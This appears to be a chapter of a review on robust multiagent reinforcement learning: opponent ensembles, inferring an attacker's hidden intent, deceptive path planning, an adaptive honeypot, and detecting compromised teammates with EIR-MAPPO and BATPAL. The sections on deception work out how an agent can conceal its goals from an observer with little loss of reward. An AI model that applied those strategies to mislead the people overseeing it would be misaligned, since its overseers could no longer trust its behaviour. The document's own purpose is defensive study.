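Shen and How tested the full method in a two-dimensional game. The ego agent is an officer, and a cloak hides whether the opponent is an ally or an enemy. The opponent loses more reward the further it is from its own base, which encourages it to get there quickly. The officer earns a reward for tagging an enemy and a large penalty for tagging an ally. The officer can't swim, so an opponent that reaches the river is safe. An enemy can run straight for its base and risk being recognised, or first head for the ally's base and take longer.

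The ensemble had four opponent policies, with discount factors of 0.9, 0.99, 0.997 and 0.9995. These correspond to looking ahead very roughly 10, 100, 300 and 2,000 steps. For comparison, Shen and How trained four more officers, each against a single opponent policy.

The officers trained against a single opponent generally earned more reward in training, and the one trained against the ensemble earned the least. Against new opponents, the order reversed and the ensemble-trained officer did best. One of the other officers did much worse in the test than in training, even though its training opponent had the same discount factor as the new opponents, 0.99. Two opponents with identical settings can learn different strategies, so matching the settings did not prevent the drop.

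Shen and How then compared officers that used an explicit belief with officers that used an LSTM. The table shows average rewards. In the last column, a lower number is better for the officer because it means the fresh enemy did worse.

| Officer | Ensemble method | Officer in training | Officer against fresh opponent | Fresh enemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit belief | Altered copies and selection by ρ | −13.2 | −14.4 | −83.0 |
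| Explicit belief | Altered copies only | −15.0 | −15.6 | −65.8 |
| Explicit belief | Neither | −11.8 | −16.5 | −58.6 |
| LSTM | Altered copies and selection by ρ | −16.5 | −17.7 | −66.2 |
| LSTM | Neither | −17.2 | −16.8 | −49.4 |

A designer choosing by training reward would have picked the belief-based officer trained with neither addition. That officer lost 4.7 points against a fresh opponent, while the one trained with the full method lost only 1.2 and finished ahead. The preprint's text describes "neither" as training against a fixed, randomly chosen subset of the ensemble, but a figure caption describes it as training against a single opponent. This inconsistency makes it hard to know how much of the improvement came from selecting the opponents well and how much from having more of them.

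The figures in the table come from the latest preprint and should not be quoted as the published results, because the versions differ. *Robust Opponent Modeling via Adversarial Ensemble Reinforcement Learning* (Shen and How, 2021), the published conference version, gives adversary, neutral and teammate as examples of possible types. It reports that self-play models, explicit type inference and ensemble training significantly improved performance, and that the agent generalised well to unseen adversaries. Its abstract doesn't mention selecting the ensemble by ρ, which the preprint presents as a main contribution.

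### A cheaper ensemble

The selection procedure is meant to keep the ensemble small because computation and memory grow in proportion to its size. Shen's doctoral thesis, *Robust and Scalable Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Adversarial Scenarios* (2022), includes a method that avoids most of this added computation and memory. Shen and How (2023) present the same method in a journal article, *Implicit Ensemble Training for Efficient and Robust Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*.

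Implicit ensemble training replaces the separate policies of a standard ensemble with one network that takes an extra random input, called a latent variable. In simplified form, the policy becomes π(a | s, z), where each value of z gives a different way of playing, so drawing a new z is like picking another member of the ensemble. Shen and How report that, in several board games and robotic tasks, this method produces policies that are more robust against unseen opponents than standard ensemble training does, with less computation and fewer training games.

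The method makes it easy to generate varied opponents, but a large number of possible values of z doesn't guarantee variety. If the network learns to ignore z, every draw gives the same opponent. A designer should check that different draws require different responses, as with the training partners in Overcooked. Type inference would also require such a network for each type, and the designer would have to average each network's action probabilities over many draws of z or distil them as before.

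### Can a plain recurrent network learn this?

Shen and How's results only partly support their 2019 conjecture that a single recurrent network would struggle both to summarise the history and to respond well to it. Against fresh opponents, the LSTM officer finished 3.3 points behind the belief-based one with the full ensemble method, but only 0.3 points behind with neither addition, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

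The comparison also changes several things at once, so it can't show which of them mattered. The belief-based officer had a model of each type, a ready-made summary of the evidence and a less noisy reward, while the LSTM had none of these. Training a belief-based officer on actual rewards would at least separate the effect of the belief from that of the reward.

Later work makes the strong form of the conjecture hard to defend. Mon-Williams et al. and Weis et al. trained recurrent agents that learned to adapt to hidden properties of their co-players when the training pool was diverse and the reward depended on those properties.

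The weaker conjecture that explicit help makes learning easier in some tasks still looks reasonable. It fits the mixed results of LIAM and MeLIBA against plain recurrent agents.

None of these later experiments tested exactly the problem Shen and How had in mind. Partners in Overcooked had no reason to hide their speed, and the agent could learn something about them in every episode. If only one co-player in ten is an attacker, nine episodes in ten contain no attack to learn from, and an attacker that imitates neutral behaviour gives the network little evidence even in the tenth. Reward alone may well be enough to learn about cooperative partners but not about rare, evasive attackers.

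An option between the two that Shen and How compared is to train a recurrent network to predict the opponent's type. The designer can do this in a simulator, where each opponent's type is known, using the loss −log p(θ | τ_t). On average, this loss is lowest when the network's output equals the true probability of each type given the history, so the network learns to approximate the Bayesian belief without a separate policy for each type. It can also learn to recognise which member of the ensemble it is facing, which the average policy can't do. Similar networks can track beliefs about several teammates at once. But the network still learns from simulated opponents, so its beliefs can just as easily be wrong about real ones.

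The output of such a network also depends on the proportion of attackers in its training data. Designers will often want attackers to be common in training so that the agent learns about them faster, but attackers may be very rare in deployment. If the agent applies Bayes' rule explicitly, the designer can just change the prior. With a trained network, the designer has to correct the output by converting it to odds, dividing by the odds of a hostile co-player in training and multiplying by the odds in deployment. If half the training opponents were hostile but only one real co-player in a thousand is, an output of 0.95 becomes a probability of about 0.02.

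## Inferring intent when the attacker conceals it

To infer intent from behaviour, a defender has to assume how an attacker with each possible intent would act. This assumption is reasonable if the attacker doesn't know that anyone is watching. An attacker that does know can act misleadingly, and can adapt if the defender changes its assumptions. The defender's inference therefore depends on a strategy that the attacker chooses in anticipation of that inference.

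Most goal recognition methods do not account for an attacker who conceals its intent. According to *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026), classical methods assume that the observed agent acts near-optimally for its goal, and they usually treat each episode separately. An agent can deceive such observers with little loss of reward. In *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025), Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues planned an agent's behaviour to mislead an observer that used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an agent's actions. The agent could lead the observer to a specific false conclusion and still earn at least 98% of the reward it would have earned without deception.

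Repeated encounters can leave the observer worse off. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies opponents that respond only to how often a player has taken each action in the past. The "deception bonus" is how much more the player can earn by misleading such an opponent than by openly committing to the best fixed policy, which may be randomised. In one game the bonus grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and the player can earn it by alternating between two actions, much like the agent with memory in the red room. Other games have no bonus, such as those where one of the opponent's actions is best whatever the player does. Finding the best deceptive sequence of actions can be computationally intractable, but an attacker may do well enough with a simple one.

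### Two servers

Suppose a network has two servers and only one is valuable. The attacker knows which, while the defender considers each equally likely. In every round, the attacker chooses a server to hit and the defender simultaneously chooses one to guard. The attacker scores 1 if it hits the valuable server while the defender is guarding the other, and 0 otherwise. Both see which server the other chose, but the defender doesn't see the score. The game comes from Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler's work on repeated games, and *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan, 2019) uses it as an example.

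If the attacker always hits the valuable server, its expected score in the first round is ½, because the defender can only guess. A defender who knows this strategy then guards that server for the rest of the game, and the attacker scores nothing more.

The attacker can instead ignore what it knows and toss a coin. It then hits the valuable server half the time, and the defender is at the other server for half of those hits, so the attacker expects ¼. The coin toss tells the defender nothing, so the attacker can expect ¼ in every later round as well. With a discount factor of γ, the total is

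¼ (1 + γ + γ² + ...) = 1 / (4(1 − γ)),

which is more than ½ whenever γ is greater than ½. An attacker that cares enough about later rounds should therefore hide what it knows rather than reveal it all at once.

There are also strategies in between. If the defender believes with probability p that A is the valuable server, an attacker that reveals nothing further can earn p(1 − p) a round. So it could hit the valuable server with a probability of 75% in the first round, which moves the defender's belief to 75/25, and hide from then on:

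| Attacker's strategy | First round | Each later round | Total if γ = 0.5 | Total if γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always hit the valuable server | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 75% in the first round, then hide | 0.375 | 0.1875 | 0.5625 | 2.06 |
| Always toss a coin | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

At γ = 0.5, leaking some information is better than either extreme. At γ = 0.9, an attacker that leaks only in the first round does best with a probability of about 53%. Its total is then 2.507, hardly more than it gets by hiding completely.

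All these figures assume that the defender knows the attacker's strategy. Suppose instead that the defender wrongly expects the attacker to hit the valuable server 90% of the time, and guards whichever server seems more likely to be valuable. If A is the valuable one, the attacker hits B first. The defender now puts the odds at 9 to 1 that B is the valuable server, so it guards B, and the attacker hits A and scores. This makes the odds even again, and the attacker can repeat the sequence. It scores an average of ½ per round for as long as the game lasts, twice what it would get by choosing servers with a coin toss.

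The attacker sometimes does better by revealing what it knows. Suppose instead that one server is a trap, and the attacker loses 1 if it hits the trap while the defender is watching that server. An attacker that knows which server is the trap can hit the other one every time. This reveals what it knows, but it loses nothing, whereas choosing a server by coin toss would lose it ¼ a round on average. In general, revealing information replaces the defender's original belief with one of several possible beliefs, spread out towards certainty. In a long game, this helps the attacker only if it earns more, on average, across those beliefs than at the original one. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues also give an example where the best strategy is to reveal part of the information.

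### Non-cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend this kind of analysis to games in which the state changes as the players act. The player who knows the reward function is an attacker with good reason to conceal it, whereas in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning that player tries to help the other learn it.

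The game is zero-sum, with finite sets of states and actions. The attacker's intent θ comes from a finite set Θ and stays fixed. Only the attacker knows θ, but both players know the prior over starting states and intents. Both players see the state s and act at the same time, the attacker choosing a and the defender d. The attacker then gains a reward R(s, a, d, s′; θ).

After each round, both players see the two actions and the new state. Neither sees the rewards during the game, because otherwise the defender could often work out the attacker's intent from its own losses.

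Each action by the attacker changes the belief b to b′ by the usual Bayesian update, except that the policy in it, π_A(a | s, θ), is now something the attacker chooses. The new state adds no further evidence, because the transition rule doesn't depend on the intent. The value of the game to the attacker satisfies

v(s, b) = max over π_A, min over π_D, of E[ R(s, a, d, s′; θ) + γ v(s′, b′) ].

The expectation is over the intent, both actions and the next state. The second term accounts for how revealing information reduces the attacker's future payoff. In the two-server game, always hitting the valuable server gives an immediate ½, but makes the next belief certain, so v is then 0. Tossing a coin gives only ¼ but leaves the belief, and so the value of the rest of the game, unchanged. Zhang and colleagues prove that applying the equation repeatedly to any initial guess for v converges to the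 true value.

### Why the defender needs a second game

The equation for v gives the attacker's strategy, but the defender can't use it to find its own strategy. The defender needs π_A to calculate b′, and it sees only the action the attacker took, not the probability π_A gave to each action.

The defender needs a strategy that works even if the attacker departs from equilibrium. In the two-server game, the attacker's equilibrium strategy is to toss a coin, and every defence does equally well against it, including guarding A every time. But if the defender always guarded A, an attacker who wanted B would notice and score 1 a round.

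Zhang and colleagues find one by building on earlier work in game theory that uses a second, "dual" game. In this game the attacker picks its own intent, and receives a bonus ζ(θ) that depends on which one it picks. The defender keeps track of the vector ζ, which has one number for each intent, instead of a belief. Its value satisfies

w(s, ζ) = min over π_D and ξ, max over a and θ, of ζ(θ) + E[ R(s, a, d, s′; θ) + γ ( w(s′, ξ_{a,s′}) − ξ_{a,s′}(θ) ) ].

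Here ξ_{a,s′} is the vector that the defender will carry into the next round if the attacker takes action a and the state becomes s′. The defender chooses these vectors in advance, so it can update ζ by observing only the action and the new state, without using the attacker's policy. With a suitable starting vector, the defender's equilibrium strategy in the dual game is also its equilibrium strategy in the original game.

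A similar, simple defence for the two-server game doesn't require the defender to decide which server the attacker is after. For each server, the defender keeps a running average of what an attacker who wanted that server would have scored so far. If only one average is above ¼, it guards that server. If both are, it guards each with a probability proportional to how far its average exceeds ¼. If neither is, it can guard either. A theorem by David Blackwell implies that this holds the attacker to an average of at most ¼ a round in the long run, whichever server it wants and however it plays.

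### Solving the game approximately

Beliefs and bonus vectors can take infinitely many values, so a computer can't apply either equation everywhere. Zhang and colleagues adapted point-based value iteration, a method for single-agent problems with hidden states, which stores values at a limited number of points. Their version, NC-PBVI, works roughly as follows:

1. For each state, store a few beliefs for the attacker's problem and a few bonus vectors for the defender's, with an initial value for each.
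2. Update the value at each stored point by solving a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software handles well. Where the program needs values at other points, interpolate between the stored ones.
3. Repeat step 2 several times.
4. Add new points that play could reach from the existing ones. For the attacker's problem, these are the beliefs that its actions would move furthest from the current belief.
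5. Return to step 2. After a set number of expansions, read both players' strategies from the solutions to the linear programs.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated network intrusions. Each network was a graph whose nodes stood for conditions in the system, such as the attacker having gained some level of access. Each link led from one condition to another and succeeded with a probability of 0.8 unless the defender blocked it that round. The attacker's intent determined how much it valued each condition. The graphs had 6 to 10 nodes, which gave 8 to 64 states and 54 to 676 actions for each player. The tests used ten possible intents and 20 random graphs of each size, and each game lasted as many rounds as its graph had nodes.

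The baseline defender inferred an intent from records of past attacks and played the equilibrium strategy for that intent, which generally differed from the attacker's real one. Attackers earned less on average against the new method than against this baseline.

Because the baseline never updated its estimate during the game, the experiment shows only that adapting is better than relying on an outdated estimate. Measuring how much the defender gains by allowing for deception would require a comparison with a defender that updates its belief but assumes the attacker's actions aren't deceptive.

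Zhang and colleagues' worked example has a similar limitation. A thief visits a museum or a gallery in each of two rounds, and values the museum at ⅔ and the gallery at ⅓. The thief gets the full value if the guard is elsewhere and half of it if the guard is there. If the thief visits the museum twice, a guard who wrongly relies on old records that favour the gallery loses 4/3 in total, while a guard who tosses a coin in the first round and then goes where the thief last went loses an average of 5/6. The second guard adapts but can still be deceived, because a thief who expects to be followed could visit the gallery first, for an average of ¼, and then take the full ⅔ from the unguarded museum, for a total of 11/12.

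### What allowing for deception is worth

Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning*, make the missing comparison in a simpler game. An attacker moves across a map towards one of two possible goals. Meanwhile, the defender commits resources to one goal or the other and can't move them later. The attacker wants as few resources as possible at its true goal, so it may head for the other goal to draw resources there. But a detour gives the defender more time.

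The defender's equilibrium strategy turns out to be a short rule that uses no belief during play. Call the goal that seemed more likely at the start goal 1, and let c_t be the closest the attacker has come to it by time t. When the attacker makes a move of length w_t, the defender commits resources to goal 1 with probability

(c_{t−1} − c_t) / w_t,

and otherwise to goal 2. A move that brings the attacker directly closer to goal 1 than ever before sends everything to goal 1. A move that sets no new record sends everything to goal 2. Against an attacker that wants goal 1, the defender's expected allocation is at least as high as if it had known the goal from the start, whatever route the attacker takes.

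Rostobaya and colleagues compared this rule with a standard goal recogniser, which assumes that shorter routes to the true goal are more likely and backs the goal it currently favours. On a 10 × 10 grid with obstacles, with a prior of 60% for goal 1, the expected allocations to the true goal were:

| Defender | Attacker wants goal 1 | Attacker wants goal 2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium rule | 15 | 6 | 11.4 |
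| Standard goal recogniser | 8.33 | 15 | 11 |

The overall difference was small, and there was none on grids without obstacles. But the attacker was playing its equilibrium strategy, which isn't designed to exploit the standard recogniser. An attacker that knew the defender was using that recogniser could do at least as well, and perhaps much better. The equilibrium rule already allows for that possibility.

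### Making it costly to hide

Besides responding to what the attacker does, the defender may be able to change the situation so that hiding is less rewarding. Suppose that in the two-server game the attacker loses c whenever it hits the worthless server. Tossing a coin then earns ¼ − c/2 a round, so it beats full revelation only if γ is greater than ½ + c. With c = 0.3, γ has to exceed 0.8 instead of ½, and once c reaches ½ the attacker never prefers tossing a coin to revealing everything.

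Research on deceptive planning has mostly left out defenders that intervene. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) points out that earlier methods assumed an observer that could not interfere, and extends them to one that can. Two other projects work from the defender's side, designing agents that act to draw out another's intent.

### A honeypot that models the attacker's beliefs

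A honeypot is a decoy computer with no real use, so defenders can safely study anyone who breaks into it. Most honeypots only record what happens. In *Active Deception using Factored Interactive POMDPs to Recognize Cyber Attacker's Intent*, Shinde, Doshi and Setayeshfar (2020) built one that chooses what to show the attacker in order to find out what the attacker wants.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a single-agent problem in which part of the state is hidden. In an interactive POMDP, the hidden part also includes a model of the other agent's beliefs, aims and abilities, so the defender has beliefs about the attacker's beliefs. This nesting could continue forever, so the designer limits it to a set number of levels. A level-0 attacker acts as if there were no active defender, and a level-1 defender assumes it faces a level-0 attacker.

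Let x be the state of the computer and m a possible model of the attacker. After the defender takes action d and observes y, its new belief is

b′(x′, m′) ∝ Σ b(x, m) · P(a | m) · P(x′ | x, d, a) · P(y | x′, d, a) · P(o | x′, d, a) · P(m′ | m, a, o).

The sum runs over the earlier values of x and m, and over the attacker's possible actions a and observations o, because the defender can't see either directly. The last factor updates the attacker's belief the way the attacker itself would. The defender can use this update to predict, before deploying a decoy, whether it will look convincing or suspicious.

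The honeypot had 11 state variables, giving 4,608 states. Each of the three types of attacker had a different goal: stealing private data, altering critical data, or gaining lasting control of the machine. Their early actions look similar in a computer's logs, so a defender that only watches can't easily tell them apart. But the defender can clearly see when an attacker interacts with decoy data. However, attackers expect a machine to hold only one kind of valuable data, so a decoy of the wrong kind makes them suspect a trap.

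Shinde and colleagues ran simulations with 30 trials, and compared their agent with a honeypot that had no decoys and one that had every decoy in place from the start:

| Honeypot | Average steps before the attacker left | Longest stay |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive agent | 5.90 | 9 |
| No decoys | 4.30 | 7 |
| All decoys from the start | 3.26 | 5 |

The adaptive agent usually began by misleading the attacker about how much access it had, which encouraged the attacker to keep searching. The agent watched what the attacker searched for, then planted a matching decoy. By the sixth step, the agent's belief had often settled entirely on the correct attacker type. On a real machine with automated attackers, the agent also kept them engaged longer than the other honeypots did. Its belief there came close to the correct type but remained less certain because the logs were noisy.

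The method works because these attackers don't expect decoys. When the attacker assigned even a 10% probability to decoys being present, it often left quickly. The original problem had moved up a level, since the defender now relied on an assumption about what the attacker knew about defenders. In the terms used here, the simulated attackers were non-robust opponents. A defender could add a level of reasoning to allow for attackers that expect decoys, but this would take more computation, and the attacker could also reason one level further.

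### Steering others towards revealing choices

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, take a more general approach that doesn't require decoys. Their robot looks for situations where people with different goals would do different things next, and tries to bring those situations about. For goals g_1 to g_n, it scores each state s by

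M(s) = Σ_{i<k} D( π(· | s, g_i), π(· | s, g_k) ),

where D measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ. A state with a score above a chosen threshold is a critical decision point. If people may follow several policies for the same goal, the robot averages them, and in tasks where earlier steps matter, the policies also depend on the history.

Before each move, the robot looks a few steps ahead at its own possible actions and the person's likely responses. It scores the outcomes by how much they advance the task and how informative the person's next choice would be. It takes the first action on the best path, observes the person's response, updates its belief and plans again.

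In a simulated kitchen, a robot and a person took turns preparing one of 30 recipes, which only the person knew. The robot tended to do jobs that many recipes had in common, such as fetching a spoon. This left the person with the steps that set the recipe apart. The task took an average of 18.7 steps if neither made a mistake, and the number of extra steps shows how much each method's wrong guesses cost:

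| Method | Extra steps |
|---|---|
| Critical decision points, using the history | 0.70 |
| Choosing actions for information gain | 7.02 |
| Critical decision points, ignoring the history | 9.46 |
| Updating a belief without steering | 11.0 |

The robot that sought information gain often settled too early on specific actions that didn't fit the recipe. Ghose and colleagues' method avoided many of these mistakes because it favoured actions that would still be useful if its guess was wrong.

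The competitive test was a game of hide-and-seek in which a robot had to catch a hider following one of six to eight possible routes. The robot showed itself briefly to make the hider dodge towards a critical decision point, then moved out of sight and watched which way the hider went. In all four simulated environments, it caught the hider faster than a robot that explored at random or one that simply chased the hider. With physical robots, it took an average of 27 steps, compared with about 66 for random exploration and 51 for chasing.

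However, the hider wasn't really trying to conceal its route. In the simulations it followed a fixed policy, and in the physical test a researcher drove it along a route from the robot's list. When it saw the robot, it made a set evasive move and then returned to its original route. A hider that understood the robot's method could wait at the decision point or deliberately take a wrong turn.

In the two-server game, a defender that assumes attackers hit the server they want will see every round as a critical decision point, but an attacker that tosses a coin reveals nothing about which server it wants. A state is informative only if the attacker would lose something by making the misleading choice, so a designer using this method against attackers should account for that loss when scoring states. The method seems better suited to partners, who usually have no reason to mislead.

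### Larger games, changing goals and unknown goals

These methods differ most in their assumptions about the attacker. Zhang and colleagues' method protects against the worst case but needs a lot of computation, because it solves a linear program for every stored point. They tested it on at most 64 states. The honeypot and the steering robot can handle larger problems, partly because they assume that the other agent follows one of a few known policies.

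Some recent work makes the worst-case approach practical in larger games. Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games* that if there are *I* possible intents, the informed player never needs to choose between more than *I* actions at any point in the game, and the uninformed player never needs more than *I* + 1. This holds even if the actions are continuous, such as directions and speeds, and it greatly reduces the number of possibilities an algorithm has to consider.

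They used this method to solve a model of American football with 22 players, where the attacking team secretly chooses between a run and a throw. Solving it took less than 30 minutes on a laptop. In the solution, the attackers made the two plays look the same for the first half second and only then committed to one. The method needs a list of intents, full knowledge of the rules and payoffs, and movements without randomness. With randomness, the attacker can no longer control precisely what the defender will believe, and the equations give only a lower bound on the value.

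| Method | Attacker's assumed behaviour | Hidden goals in the tests | Largest problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Worst case | 10 | 64 states |
| Rostobaya and colleagues | Worst case | 2 | 20 × 20 grid |
| Ghimire and colleagues | Worst case | 2 | 22 players, continuous movement |
| Shinde and colleagues | Unaware of the defender | 3 | 4,608 states |
| Ghose and colleagues | One of a list of policies | 30 recipes or 6–8 routes | Kitchen with 30 recipes |

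All five assume that the goal stays the same. If it can change, what the defender has learned goes out of date. Suppose the valuable server switches with a probability of 5% each round. A defender that was certain which server was valuable would be only 67% sure after ten rounds with no new evidence. The switching also gives the attacker new information to exploit. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues show how to calculate the attacker's best strategy when there are two possible states that change at random. Depending on the payoffs, the attacker may alternate between periods of revealing nothing and periods of revealing something. Their method doesn't cover an attacker that changes its goal in response to the defender.

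The list of goals is harder to do without. The worst-case guarantees apply only to intents on the list, so a defender with running averages for servers A and B has no protection against an attacker that wants a third server. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem, Howell and colleagues, 2025) avoids the list by estimating the adversary's cost function directly and updating the estimate after each observation. But the method assumes that behaviour reflects what the adversary wants, and Kim and colleagues showed that an agent can mislead an observer who assumes this, with little loss to itself. A defender can use the estimate to notice that an attacker may want something that isn't on the list, and then add that goal to the list used by a worst-case method.

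## Detecting a compromised teammate

The defenders in the last section knew which player was the attacker and had to infer its goal. A team trained to cooperate has a harder problem if one of its members fails or an attacker takes control of it. The other members don't know which one is compromised, what it is now trying to do, or whether it is just broken.

When a faulty teammate keeps acting and still appears to work, the failure is called Byzantine. In *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, Sun and Wang (2026) point out that filtering out corrupted messages is not enough, because the teammate's own actions do the damage.

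One compromised member can make a whole team fail. In *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, Kazari and Dán (2026) trained a team of five agents to fight battles in StarCraft II, and the team won 96% of them. When they replaced one member with an agent trained to minimise the team's reward, the team won none.

### Training for the worst case

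The standard defence is to choose the team policy π that does best against the most damaging attacker ρ:

max over π, min over ρ, of U(π, ρ),

where U is the team's expected return. In practice, the designer trains both sides together. If training found the true solution, the team would have a guaranteed minimum return whatever the compromised member did.

One difficulty is the number of possible sets of compromised members, which is 31 for a team of five and 1,023 for a team of ten. Some methods avoid this by having each agent treat all the others as attackers, which tends to make agents too pessimistic to cooperate well. Others train on many of these cases separately, but according to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023), they often explore each case too little, so the attackers stay weak in training and the team remains vulnerable to stronger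 ones.

The caution also lowers reward when there is no attacker. In level-based foraging, one of Kazari and Dán's tasks, an ordinary team scored 0.97 in this case, on a scale where 1 was about the best result, while three teams trained against worst-case attackers scored between 0.59 and 0.79.

A compromised teammate is not necessarily the worst case, because an attacker may have a goal other than making the team fail, and a broken robot has no goal. The best response to such a partner can be very different from the policy that guards against the worst case.

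### EIR-MAPPO: a belief about who is compromised

*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives each agent a belief about which partner is compromised. Its method, EIR-MAPPO, builds on MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams. Each agent has a type θ, which is 1 if the agent is compromised and 0 otherwise. Types stay fixed for the episode, and only one agent can be compromised.

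Earlier methods in effect looked for a policy that maximises

Σ_θ p(θ) · min over ρ of V_θ(π, ρ),

where p(θ) is the prior probability of each case and V_θ is the team's return in that case. One policy has to serve for every case, whatever the agent has seen. EIR-MAPPO replaces p(θ) with p(θ | τ_t), the agent's belief given its history. The agent can then work closely with partners it trusts while guarding against the one it suspects.

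An agent doesn't have the other agents' policies in deployment, so it can't update this belief exactly. Li and colleagues instead train a network on the simulator's true types, using the same cross-entropy loss as the type predictors described earlier. The attacker learns on a faster timescale than the team, so the team always trains against something close to the worst attack on its current policy.

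Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the belief converges to the truth as time goes to infinity, and that the belief-based policy then does at least as well as one based on the prior. The proof doesn't show how long this takes, which matters in a battle that may end quickly.

In a StarCraft battle, EIR-MAPPO did about as well as a version that received everyone's true type. A version without the belief made mistakes. In one game, the attacker advanced and two half-healthy partners retreated as if it were coming to help them. The enemy then killed a third, weaker partner that their retreat had left exposed. The EIR-MAPPO team sent a healthy member forward to shield the weak ones and concentrated its fire on one enemy at a time.

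Li and colleagues also reported that EIR-MAPPO withstood corrupted observations, which it had not encountered in training. They reasoned that a corrupted observation does harm only by changing an agent's action. However, *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which has several of the same authors, cites EIR-MAPPO as a method that remains vulnerable to corrupted observations. Designers should therefore test for this vulnerability separately.

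EIR-MAPPO's main weakness is that its belief covers which agent is compromised but not how that agent behaves. Training exposes the network only to attackers that have learned to do as much harm as possible, so its belief may be wrong about a compromised partner that behaves differently.

### BATPAL: grading attacks by the damage they do

Kazari and Dán's method, BATPAL, trains the team against attackers of different strengths and has it infer the strength as well as the culprit. An attacker's reward function is private and could be almost anything, but a designer can measure how much an attack costs a known team. The method works as follows:

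1. Train a reference team with no attackers, and call its expected return Vmax. Then train an attacker to do as much damage as possible to this team, and call the return it leaves Vmin.
2. Define the severity of any attack as (Vmax − V) / (Vmax − Vmin), where V is the return the reference team gets under that attack. Severity is 0 for a harmless partner and 1 for the worst possible attacker.
3. Divide this range into K equal levels. Level k covers severities above (k − 1)/K and up to k/K.
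4. For each level, train an attacker to do as much damage as it can to the current team without leaving its level.
5. Train a belief network, a GRU with 128 hidden units, to predict from an agent's history whether a partner is compromised, which one, and at which level. The simulator supplies the true answer, and the loss is again cross-entropy.
6. Give the belief to the team's policy, and train the policy on reward with MAPPO.
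7. Repeat steps 4 to 6. In each round, draw one case at random and update only the attacker for that case, along with the team and the belief network.

For example, suppose the reference team earns 20 without an attack and 4 under the worst attack. An attack that leaves it with 12 has a severity of (20 − 12) / (20 − 4) = 0.5. With four levels, 0.5 is at the top of level 2.

Like Shen and How's ensembles, the levels are meant to give the team a variety of opponents, but here the opponents differ by a measured amount in the damage they do.

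Step 4 is unusual because it involves two separate games. The attacker's damage counts in games with the current team, but its level depends on games with the reference team. To combine them, Kazari and Dán have the attacker minimise

V_current − λ log(V_ref − l) − λ log(h − V_ref),

where V_current and V_ref are the returns of the two teams under the attack, and l and h are the lowest and highest returns allowed at that level. For level 2 in the example, these are 12 and 16. As V_ref approaches either limit, one of the logarithms falls towards minus infinity, so the penalty grows without bound. The constant λ sets how strongly the penalty acts inside the range.

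The penalty is very sensitive to errors near the limits, so Kazari and Dán use PPO, which keeps each policy change small. An attacker that leaves its level, or comes very close to a limit, stops trying to do damage and learns only to get back inside. Kazari and Dán prove that a version of the method with carefully chosen step sizes converges, but the practical version doesn't have this guarantee.

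### What the levels guarantee

Regret is how much less the team earns than it would with the best possible response to the attack. Kazari and Dán prove that, if agents see the full state, a team trained specifically for level k has a regret of at most

(k/K) · (Vmax − Vmin).

With a single level, which amounts to ordinary worst-case training, the limit in the example is 16. With four levels, the limit is 8 for the level 2 attack and still 16 at level 4.

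No team can earn more than 20. Even the worst attack in level 2 leaves the reference team with 12, so the best policy for that level guarantees at least 12. These bounds differ by 8.

But the reference team, which has no defence, also meets this limit. It earns 12 against the attack in the example, so it can't be more than 8 short of the best response. The result therefore shows that training for a level avoids the excessive caution of worst-case training, but not that it works better than having no defence. It also doesn't apply directly to the finished BATPAL team, which uses one policy for all levels and has to infer which level it faces.

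Kazari and Dán also argue that attackers at different levels should behave differently enough for partners to tell them apart. They prove that the average KL divergence between two attackers' policies is at least

((1 − γ)² / 2) · (difference in the reference team's return)²,

if rewards lie between −1 and 1. This guarantees very little in practice. With the discount factor they used, γ = 0.99, a difference of 8 points ensures a divergence of only 0.0032. The case for severity levels therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

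### Ten attacks in four environments

The main tests used two StarCraft battles (2s3z with five agents and MMM with ten), level-based foraging with five agents, and Spread, a navigation task with three agents. BATPAL used four severity levels. Kazari and Dán compared it with ordinary MAPPO, EIR-MAPPO and two other methods they adapted to teams, Gen-Maxmin and RAP. In Gen-Maxmin, the training attacker does as much harm as it can about half the time and otherwise cooperates. RAP trains against a population of attackers, but all of them try to do as much harm as they can.

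Each team faced the same ten attacks:

- four from BATPAL's own training, one for each level;
- three from the training of EIR-MAPPO, Gen-Maxmin and RAP;
- three that no team had trained with. One of these, ACT, minimises the team's reward. The other two, DYN-1 and DYN-2, also try to look normal, and DYN-2 gives this more weight.

The table shows each team's lowest score across the ten attacks. The StarCraft figures are win rates, and the others are rewards rescaled to run from about 0 to 1.

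| Environment | BATPAL | EIR-MAPPO | Gen-Maxmin | RAP | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Spread | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| StarCraft 2s3z | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| StarCraft MMM | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.37 |

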